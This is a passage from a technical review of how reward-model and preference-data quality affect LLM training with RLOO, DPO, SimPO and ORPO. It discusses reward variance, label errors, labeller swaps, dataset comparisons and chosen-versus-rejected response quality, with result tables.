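The proxy orders all four responses correctly, and both rewards run from 0 to 1. But the reward variance is 0.044 under the reference and 0.005 under the proxy. If each response has its own adjustable score, the first policy-gradient step raises B's score in proportion to B's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That product is $0.49 \times 0.2 = 0.098$ with the reference and $0.49 \times 0.01 = 0.0049$ with the proxy, so the policy initially learns to prefer B 20 times more slowly with the proxy.

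Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain in reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that the best proxy can differ between starting policies, because each policy gives high probability to different responses.

The experiments tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a policy-gradient method, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the reference. Five of the six proxies learned from different mixtures of responses from the starting policy and from UltraFeedback. The sixth was an artificial proxy that ranked responses in the same order as the reference but squeezed the scores closer together. The table shows the proxies from the two extremes of the mixture, the artificial proxy and the reference.

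| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback responses only | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial proxy | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial proxy raised the reference reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned proxy raised the reference reward more than training on the reference reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned proxies levelled off sooner and could turn into losses. After one epoch, the gain in reference reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

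These correlations are based on only six proxies, and the artificial one strongly influences them. The five learned proxies have exactly the same ranking by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation with accuracy therefore depends on a proxy that the researchers built to be accurate and slow. That proxy proves that accuracy is not enough for policy-gradient training, but it does not show that accurate reward models usually train policies badly.

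In an experiment with four public reward models, the proxy that produced the best policy depended on the starting model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting model, and training against it increased the proxy reward the most, but this did not lead to a higher reference reward because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

### Harmful and harmless errors

Two proxies can also differ in which responses they misjudge. Shang and colleagues sort proxy errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. Overrating a bad response is the familiar harmful error, since the policy may learn to write it. An error about a response that the policy almost never writes is harmless, because the policy gradient weights each response by its probability.

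Underrating a mediocre response can even help, because training can stall on that response if it is rated accurately. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The policy's average reward is −0.44. If each response has its own score, the first gradient step raises the mediocre response's score by $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.372$ and the best response's score by $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.0144$. The mediocre response's score grows about 26 times faster, so that response can take nearly all the probability. Training then stalls, because the gradient almost vanishes once a policy writes nearly the same response every time.

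If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, only the best response has an above-average reward, and the policy moves towards it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best response starts out rare enough. For the same reason, wrongly giving a bad response a middling proxy reward can delay training, even if the proxy scores the best response higher.

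Initial reward variance cannot explain this effect, because in the proof the variance starts higher under the reference reward, yet the policy trains more slowly. The variance collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre response. The result also depends on the responses being unrelated. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning the mediocre response can help the policy reach the best one.

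In tests with real reward models, Shang and colleagues also tried an accuracy measure that gives less weight to responses the policy rarely writes, but it brought no consistent improvement. Accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench 2 was a markedly worse guide than accuracy on the training prompts.

### Whether these explanations apply to DPO, SimPO and ORPO

Only Raychev and colleagues used DPO in these experiments, and they used it online. None of the experiments trained a policy with offline DPO, SimPO or ORPO, but the loss functions still show which of the explanations could apply to these methods.

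Reward variance has no direct effect when the developer uses a proxy only to mark which response is better. In the example with A, B, C and D, the proxy and the reference would give the same marks for every pair, so all three methods would produce the same policy with either reward. The difference between two responses' rewards matters again if the developer draws the marks at random from the Bradley-Terry formula. B would then be marked better than A 60% of the time with the reference but only 50.5% of the time with the proxy, so the proxy's marks would be nearly random.

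Reward errors that are harmless in policy-gradient training can be harmful in offline DPO. If each response has its own score, DPO's update on a pair does not shrink when both responses are improbable, so a wrong label on text the policy would never write changes the scores as much as any other wrong label. In a real model, responses share parameters, so that update can also affect text that users see. Online DPO avoids most of this problem because it rarely samples such responses. Errors in ranking two poor responses also matter, because DPO learns to favour the worse one if the proxy reverses their order.

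Raychev and colleagues offer an explanation for DPO based on the gradient. Swapping a pair's preference label adds the pair's margin $m$ to the loss, and so adds $\nabla_\theta m$ to the gradient. A labeller's errors therefore change the gradient by the sum of these terms over the mislabelled pairs. If 100 such terms each have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 10. If every error favours the same habit, such as a stock opening line, the length can approach 100. Two labellers with the same accuracy can therefore cause very different amounts of damage. Raychev and colleagues did not measure these gradients, so this remains a possible explanation of their result.

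The same calculation works for the other two losses. With SimPO, write $z$ for the scaled difference in average log-probability. A wrong mark adds $\nabla_\theta z$ multiplied by $\sigma(\gamma+z)+\sigma(\gamma-z)$, a factor between 1 and 2. With ORPO, and with $y_w$ as the response that is really better, it adds

$$\nabla_\theta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)} + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.$$

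The first part comes from the fine-tuning term. With $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 and typical token probabilities near 0.5, the first part is two to five times as large as the second. Errors in the same direction should therefore add up under all three losses, and in ORPO they affect the model mainly through the text it learns to imitate.

Best-of-n results may be a better guide to offline training than policy-gradient results, at least for datasets that pair the best of several sampled responses with the worst. The chosen response in each pair comes from best-of-n selection, usually with an $n$ of about five instead of 1,280. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate proxy is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever its reward variance. An imperfect proxy does no harm in best-of-n if it still ranks the best response first, but best-against-worst pairs also depend on which response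 the proxy ranks last.

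## Experiments that replace the reward model that labels the data

The result of a simulation depends on its reference reward, which may share the faults of the proxies it is used to grade. Frick and colleagues avoided this problem by using human judgements. They labelled the same responses with nine reward models, trained a language model with DPO on each set of labels, and collected 12,190 human votes on the trained models.

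### Nine labellers for one DPO recipe

The researchers took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. They added 500 prompts from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each prompt, at random sampling temperatures to make the responses more diverse. Each reward model scored all 128,000 responses, and its scores determined one preference pair per prompt. The DPO settings were the same for all nine datasets, with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

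For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained models with one another and with three existing Llama models. They saw the models' names only after voting. An estimated 6,120 people took part, casting about two votes each. The Arena scores below work like the Elo ratings described earlier. The table also shows, for the separate set of 16,038 votes, how often each reward model agreed with individual voters and how well its ranking of 20 language models correlated with the voters' ranking.

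| Labeller | Agreement with votes | Spearman, 20 models | Arena score after DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| *None (starting model)* | – | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
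| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The trained models' scores range from 1172 to 1216. A gap of 44 points means voters should prefer the top model's answer to the bottom model's about 56% of the time. The gap is nearly as large as the 50 points between the starting model and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Training on the labels from Athene-RM-70B raised the starting model's score by 38 points.

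DPO with labels from four of the labellers produced models whose intervals lie entirely above the starting model's. The model trained with ArmoRM's labels may also be better than the starting model, but their intervals overlap slightly. The other four trained models scored 2 to 6 points below the starting model. Their intervals overlap almost completely with the starting model's, so the votes are not good evidence that training made them better or worse.

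Larger reward models were not reliably better labellers. Nemotron-4-340B, the largest of the nine, came last. Labels from InternLM2-7B led to a score 31 points higher than labels from its 20-billion-parameter relative did, and the intervals for the two scores are far apart.

Each score's interval extends about 10 points either side. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 14 points. The top three models are therefore too close to rank from these votes, but the gap between the first and the fourth is larger than the uncertainty. The intervals also don't include variation between training runs. In the flipped-label experiments by Luo and colleagues, the standard deviation of DPO's win rate across seeds was up to 1.8 percentage points, or about 12 Arena points. Variation of that size would make the ranking uncertain for much of the middle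 of the table.

Frick and colleagues also adjusted the scores for response length and formatting. The range shrank only from 44 to 39 points, and the top five labellers kept their order. Most of the difference between the labellers therefore did not come from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

### Which measures predicted the votes

The reward models' agreement with individual votes has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the Arena scores in the table. How well they rank 20 language models, measured by Spearman correlation, is almost unrelated to those scores (−0.05). Kendall correlation was no better a predictor, although one might expect a reward model that ranks language models correctly to be a good labeller.

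Two reward models show why the rank correlations failed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models better than any other labeller in the experiment, but it agreed with the fewest individual votes and its labels brought no improvement. OffsetBias ranked the language models worst, but its labels produced the fourth-best result. Rankings average out errors on individual pairs. They also depend on telling strong models from weak ones, which did not help the labellers in this experiment because they had to choose between 16 answers by the same language model.

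Nine points are too few to establish how strongly the scores are related to accuracy. A standard 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Without the two Athene models, which have both the highest accuracy and the highest scores, the correlation falls to 0.28. These two most influential points come from closely related reward models built by one team. Four of the study's researchers also worked on the Athene models, but this is unlikely to have affected the scores because the voters did not know which model they were judging.

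Accuracy also predicts Arena scores too imprecisely to choose between similar labellers. Across the nine labellers, an extra point of accuracy goes with about 4 extra Arena points, but predictions based on accuracy are typically off by about 13. Labels from the Llama-based Skywork model brought no improvement, even though it had the third-highest accuracy. OffsetBias had the second-lowest accuracy, agreeing with voters slightly less often than a simple baseline that favours longer responses (59.8%), but the model trained on its labels was clearly better than the starting model.

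The best of more than 70 combinations of metric and subject area reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. With nine data points, about one in 40 unrelated metrics would reach 0.67 or more by chance. The highest of so many correlations is therefore likely to be an overestimate, even though many of the metrics measure similar things.

Other results from the search are worth testing on more reward models:

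- Accuracy on problems with a checkable answer also predicted the votes, and mathematics was the most useful single subject. The published accuracies on MATH have a correlation of about 0.75 with the Arena scores, so there is little reason to prefer human votes over mathematics problems on this evidence.
- A reward model's weakest subjects predicted the result better than its average. Accuracy summarised in this way reached a correlation of 0.80. The researchers suggest that training can exploit any area in which the labeller is weak.
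- Scores on the public benchmark RewardBench had a negative correlation with the votes. The researchers had chosen popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so this result covers only a narrow range of scores and may not hold for weaker models.

### How often the labellers agreed with one another

Accuracy measures how often a labeller agrees with people, and it is a poor guide to how often two labellers agree with each other. Athene-RM-70B matched 66.6% of the votes and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched 56.6%. If the second model was correct only where the first was, they would have agreed on 90% of the pairs. If their mistakes overlapped as little as possible, they would have agreed on 23%, and if their mistakes were independent, on 52%.

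Frick and colleagues do not report how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16, or how many training pairs differed between the datasets. Replacing the labeller changed the outcome by up to 44 points, but without these figures we cannot tell how that change relates to the share of pairs affected. Two labellers could produce equally good models from very different pairs, or models of different quality from mostly the same pairs.

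The experiment also used only DPO, so it cannot show whether SimPO or ORPO would have been more or less sensitive to the same nine labellers.

### Two labellers for DPO, SimPO and ORPO

Meng and colleagues used several preference optimisation methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of its own five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM ranked the responses for the first version of the data, and ArmoRM, which they describe as a stronger reward model, ranked them for the second. For both versions, GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in percent.

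| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: PairRM | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2, raw: PairRM | ArmoRM | Arena-Hard: PairRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 37.9 | 47.5 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 40.5 | 47.5 | 33.8 | 36.5 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 25.8 | 28.2 |

All three methods do better on every measure with ArmoRM's labels. The length-controlled win rate rises by 7.9 points for DPO, 9.0 for SimPO and 9.6 for ORPO. The standard deviation of a single win rate is about 1.4 points, so the increases are too similar to rank the methods by sensitivity.

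On these benchmarks, SimPO leads DPO and DPO leads ORPO with either labeller, except that SimPO's 2.6-point lead over DPO in raw win rate becomes a tie with ArmoRM's labels. DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 became about 6% longer with those labels, while SimPO's and ORPO's became slightly shorter. This difference in length helps explain why SimPO still leads after the correction for length.

The choice of labeller can matter more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. DPO with ArmoRM's labels has a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, compared with 44.7% for SimPO with PairRM's. The gap between DPO and ORPO is larger, and ORPO with ArmoRM's better labels still does slightly worse than DPO with PairRM's.

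The methods differ more when compared by their gains over the starting model. With PairRM's labels, ORPO achieved only 21% of the length-controlled gain that it made with ArmoRM's, compared with 64% for DPO and 68% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, ORPO achieved 59% and the other two about 80%. By this measure ORPO depends most on the labeller, perhaps because of its fine-tuning term on the chosen response. But ORPO's length-controlled gain with PairRM's labels was only 2.5 points, so a small error in that figure would change the percentage considerably.

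Meng and colleagues tested six other methods with both labellers, and some of them changed rank. KTO, which learns from individual responses instead of pairs, gained only 1 point of length-controlled win rate from the new labels, while IPO gained 11. ORPO rose from eighth to fifth of the nine methods, and KTO fell from fifth to joint seventh. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.85. On Arena-Hard, IPO went from 3.3 points behind SimPO to 0.1 points ahead, effectively a tie.

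The researchers conclude that better data reduces the differences between methods. This is true of the four strongest methods, DPO, SimPO, IPO and R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty), whose range of length-controlled win rates narrowed from 9.1 points to 6.9. Across all nine methods, however, the gap between the best and the worst grew slightly on all three measures.

### What changed besides the labeller

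Meng and colleagues describe the second version as a new ranking of data they had generated, which suggests that the five responses per prompt stayed the same. They do not state this outright, and even if the responses are the same, the selected pairs can differ.

SimPO's settings changed too. With PairRM's labels, $\beta$ was 2.5 and the target margin $\gamma$ was 1.4. With ArmoRM's labels, they were 10 and 3. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is the target for how far the chosen response's average log-probability per token should exceed the rejected response's, and it fell from 0.56 to 0.30. The new $\beta$ is also far outside the original search range. Some of SimPO's improvement may therefore come from the new settings, but measuring how much would require a run that changes only the labels.

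The learning rate can matter as much as the labeller. In a later test, Meng and colleagues trained the same Llama model with SimPO at three learning rates. The highest rate gave the 53.7% in the table. Halving it gave 44.6%, almost exactly what SimPO scored with PairRM's labels at the highest rate. The halved rate also did much less damage to the model's mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the starting model scored 78.5%. After SimPO training, it scored 77.0% at the halved rate and 57.4% at the highest. A comparison of labellers at one learning rate might therefore give a different result at another.

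The order of the three methods also depends on what the researcher measures. Meng and colleagues ran six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, including GSM8K under different test conditions:

| Method | Average of six tests: PairRM | ArmoRM | GSM8K: PairRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.9 | 66.9 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 65.9 | 66.3 | 49.8 | 54.5 |
| SimPO | 65.3 | 67.7 | 50.7 | 55.7 |
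| ORPO | 66.9 | 68.5 | 64.6 | 66.7 |

ORPO, the weakest of the three on the chat benchmarks, has the best average here with both labellers. DPO leads SimPO by 0.6 points with PairRM's labels but trails it by 1.4 with ArmoRM's. These differences are small, and each comes from a single set of trained models. All three methods still lower mathematics performance with the new labels, but by less.

ORPO's fine-tuning term probably explains much of this pattern. With ArmoRM's labels, adding a similar term to SimPO raised its GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% and lowered its length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%, bringing both closer to ORPO's.

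### A second team with the same labeller

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same recipe in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. They sampled five responses per UltraFeedback prompt from the starting model and used ArmoRM to pick the best and the worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which show how much scores can differ between teams using the same labeller.

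| Model and method | First team, PairRM | First team, ArmoRM | Second team, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, starting model | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, starting model | 17.1 | – | 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 26.8 | – | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ORPO | 24.5 | – | 24.0 |

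For DPO on Llama, both teams measured a gain of about 20 points over the starting model with ArmoRM's labels. For ORPO, the first team measured a gain of 12.1 points, but the second measured only 3.8, which is close to the 2.5 points that the first team measured with PairRM's labels. It is therefore doubtful that a better labeller reliably helps ORPO as much as the first team found.

The Mistral results differ even more. DPO beat ORPO by 2.3 points with PairRM's labels but trailed it by 1.5 with ArmoRM's. But the starting model's score also differs by 4.2 points between the teams, so something besides the labeller changed. The reversal could come from the model version, the sampled responses, the tuning or the test conditions.

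Sun and colleagues were mainly testing their own method, $\gamma$-PO, which replaces SimPO's fixed target margin with a separate one for each pair. The margin is smaller when the implicit rewards of the pair's two responses are close and larger when they are far apart, which reduces the influence of near-ties relative to clear preferences. They found that Mistral trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback gave the two responses similar implicit rewards in most of the training pairs.

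Near-ties are also the pairs that a new labeller seems most likely to reverse, so giving them less weight might make a method less sensitive to a change of labeller. On Mistral, $\gamma$-PO raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points and its Arena-Hard score from 20.7% to 22.9%. Both results use ArmoRM's labels, so they don't show whether the method is robust to a different labeller.

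### A labeller that resembles the judge

A new labeller can raise a win rate by improving the model or by making its answers more like those the judge prefers. GPT-4 Turbo is the judge on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Many reward models were trained on GPT-4 ratings, so they may share some of its preferences. If ArmoRM's preferences are closer to GPT-4 Turbo's than PairRM's are, the benchmarks will exaggerate the benefit of ArmoRM's labels.

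Arena scores, which are based on human votes, allow a rough check. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, DPO with ArmoRM's labels raised the Arena score by 11 points, which corresponds to a win rate of just under 52% against the starting model. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, the same method and labeller raised the raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 25.3% to 47.5%, which would be a gain of about 170 points on the Arena scale.

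This gap could be partly due to the human experiment starting from a newer version of Llama and using a response of random rank, instead of the worst one, as the rejected response. A single AI judge is also likely to be more consistent than thousands of voters, which makes the same difference in quality look larger. Still, the comparison is a reason not to read the benchmark gains as gains in what people prefer.

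ArmoRM's labels can also produce a model that people rate more highly. Meng and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO on these labels, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where users compare models, the trained version ranked 25th and the original 36th. They did not train a Gemma model with PairRM's labels, so this result does not show whether users would have noticed the change of labeller.

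## Experiments that replace the preference dataset

Besides the prompts, responses and labels, a new dataset can change the number of pairs and the mix of subjects.

### Five public datasets and one DPO recipe

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight language models with DPO on each of five public datasets, using the same training settings throughout. They tested every model on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code.

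TuluDPO is a large mixture from Tulu 3, an open training project. ORPO-DPO-mix is named after the ORPO method, but the researchers trained on it with DPO. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings, and Code-Preference-Pairs pairs working programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs. The table gives the average benchmark score for three of the eight models.

| Dataset | Size | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | SmolLM-3-3B |
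|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (starting model)* | – | 50.1 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 50.9 |
| ORPO-DPO-mix | 44,218 | 52.1 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 49.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 46.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 45.9 |

TuluDPO gave the best average score for all eight models, with a mean gain of 3.1 points over the starting models. The ranking of the other datasets varied by model. ORPO-DPO-mix did better than UltraFeedback for three models and worse for five, and it left SmolLM-3 slightly worse than before training.

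It is hard to say why TuluDPO gave the best results. It includes much of UltraFeedback and has more than four times as many pairs. With the same settings, a larger dataset also means more training steps, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the pairs' quality from the effect of their number.

The averages also hide large changes in individual skills. Code-Preference-Pairs gave Llama the lowest average of the five datasets but the best result on HumanEval, a programming test, where it raised the score from 57.9% to 70.7%. It lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%.

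### Labels that a reward model disputes

Djuhera and colleagues also scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model that was not used to label the data. In the four general datasets, the chosen response scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The scores matched the labels more often in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful answer.

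The researchers treat the other 20 to 30% as faulty pairs, but the reward model may be wrong about some of them. The nine reward models that Frick and colleagues tested matched only 57 to 67% of individual human votes. Many of the disputed pairs may also be near-ties. UltraFeedback sometimes gives both responses in a pair the same score, and in HelpSteer2 the reward differences cluster around zero. The researchers built the HelpSteer2 pairs themselves by averaging ratings that include complexity and verbosity, so a response could be chosen partly for its length.

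### What the curated mixture gained

The researchers used these scores to build a mixture, UltraMix, from the five datasets. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that the reward model also preferred, then dropped those whose chosen response had a low reward. This left 170,000 pairs. This version did poorly on code and instruction following, so they added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and then 3,000 on reasoning and requests for information.

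| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, 273,000 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

For Llama, removing the disputed and low-quality pairs made the dataset much smaller but raised the average by only 0.2 points. The 20,000 added pairs raised it by another 1.9 points. Filtering by the difference in reward, similar to the earlier RIP method, gave 54.0 for Llama and 59.6 for Qwen, which was no real improvement on TuluDPO. The mix of subjects therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as removing doubtful labels.

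The final mixture beat TuluDPO for all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Adding the last 3,000 pairs, under 2% of the data, improved every model by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers chose the additions after seeing which benchmark scores had dropped, then measured the gain on the same benchmarks, so part of that gain might disappear on new tests.

### Chosen and rejected responses

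*What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes the case that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. Its theory starts from the simplifying assumption that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. Two responses $y$ and $y'$ then appear with $y$ as the chosen one in proportion to $\pi_w(y)\pi_l(y')$, and with $y'$ as the chosen one in proportion to $\pi_w(y')\pi_l(y)$. The DPO loss on these two responses is lowest when the implicit reward margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between those frequencies:

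$$\hat r(y) - \hat r(y') = \log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(y')}{\pi_l(y')}.$$

An unrestricted policy can satisfy this for every pair at once, which gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The result holds even if the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. It is also symmetric between chosen and rejected responses, since doubling how often a response is chosen has the same effect as halving how often it is rejected. The paper's argument for an asymmetry concerns responses that are rarely chosen. Their probability after training is close to zero anyway, so how often each is rejected hardly matters.

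An invented example with four responses shows when this argument works. It uses $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that assigns all four the same probability. A is the chosen response in 70% of pairs, B in 28%, and C and D in 1% each.

| Shares of A, B, C and D among rejected responses | Trained policy: A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 60%, 10% | 82% | 16% | 0% | 1% |
| 10%, 20%, 10%, 60% (C and D exchanged) | 82% | 16% | 1% | 0% |
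| 20%, 10%, 60%, 10% (A and B exchanged) | 55% | 44% | 0% | 2% |

Swapping the two bad responses barely changes the policy, but swapping the two good ones changes it greatly because A is then rejected more often. Rejected responses can therefore affect the policy when they resemble the chosen ones.

To test the claim, the researchers collected five responses of different quality for each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these responses, with three runs for each. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

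| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, the win rate varies by 10.7 points when the chosen response is changed and by 2.9 when the rejected response is changed. On Open Assistant 2, the ranges are 5.7 and 1.7, so the chosen response clearly matters more on both datasets. But each improvement in the rejected responses on UltraFeedback lowered the win rate and the scores for general knowledge and instruction following, so the paper goes too far in finding no steady trend for the rejected response.

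Each step in the table also changes the gap in quality between the two responses. A second experiment on UltraFeedback separates the effect of this gap from the effect of the chosen response's quality. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The quality of the chosen responses still mattered more after correcting for the different sizes of these changes. Each extra unit of reward on the chosen response raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, compared with less than 1 point for each extra unit of gap.

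The source of the rejected responses mattered more than their quality. Mixing in 10% of data with rejected responses from the model itself raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With low-quality chosen responses, the same change raised it by only 1.9 points. This suggests that a developer who already has good chosen responses can still improve the model by adding the model's own rejected responses.

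### When DPO resembles imitation

In an online variant, the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy generates the rejected ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that DPO then approximates ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on every pair is close to one half. The rejected part of the gradient is then an average of $\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's responses, which is zero because the probabilities add up to one. This leaves the chosen part and a weak penalty on distance from the reference model.

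The experimental results match the theory. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. Most of the benefit in this setting came from imitating good examples, so a wrong label would do harm mainly by giving the model a bad example to imitate.

### Pairs from the same model and from different models

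Two responses can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as tone, layout or length. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a ratio that compares the useful difference within a pair to the total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, according to a reward model. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. Pairs with a large $p_\Delta$ include those that Chen and colleagues found DPO rarely reorders.

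The average reward margins in this study are only 0.01 to 0.04, so the numerator is about a quarter of the margin. The edit distance makes up most of the denominator. The ratio is therefore close to the gain in reward per changed token. It depends on the scale of the reward model, so ratios from different reward models are not comparable.

Huang and Goyal built several datasets from the UltraFeedback prompts and trained small models on them with DPO. For datasets in which both responses came from the same model, they sampled five responses and kept the best and worst according to ArmoRM. For datasets that used two models, they took one response from each. The table gives the average ratio, multiplied by 100,000, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

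| Source of the responses | Llama-2-7B: ratio | Win rate | Llama-3.2-1B: ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (starting model)* | – | 12.6 | – | 14.2 |
| The model in training | 4.54 | 22.4 | 7.53 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.87 | 15.9 | 3.15 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.59 | 15.5 | 1.68 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral, labels from ArmoRM | 1.13 | 14.1 | 1.17 | 20.0 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 0.43 | 13.3 | 0.44 | 10.3 |

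Pairs from a single model usually gave better results than mixed pairs, though for Llama-3.2 the mixed pairs with ArmoRM's labels did slightly better than the pairs from Mistral alone. Over a larger collection of datasets, the ratio had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the gain in win rate, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in the gain. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward margin alone, and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two measures of distance. The ratio's benefit levelled off at high values.

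The last two rows of the table use the same responses, so they isolate the effect of the labels. ArmoRM scored Gemma's response higher in roughly 70% of the pairs, so always choosing Gemma's response reverses about 30% of the labels. This turned a 6-point gain into a 4-point loss for Llama-3.2, but made a difference of less than 1 point for Llama-2. The reversed labels all favour Gemma, and the trained models picked up features of its style, such as emojis. The damage to Llama-3.2 therefore fits the earlier finding that systematic errors can do more harm than random ones.

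For each prompt, Huang and Goyal then selected the pair with the highest ratio from the existing pool, instead of the best and worst responses. For Llama-3.2 with its own responses, this lowered the average reward margin by 15% but made the two responses much more alike. They report better benchmark results than with the original pairs. The pair with the widest reward margin is therefore not always the best choice, which fits the experiments on chosen quality, where a wider margin helped only a little.

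### The effect of data against the effect of the algorithm

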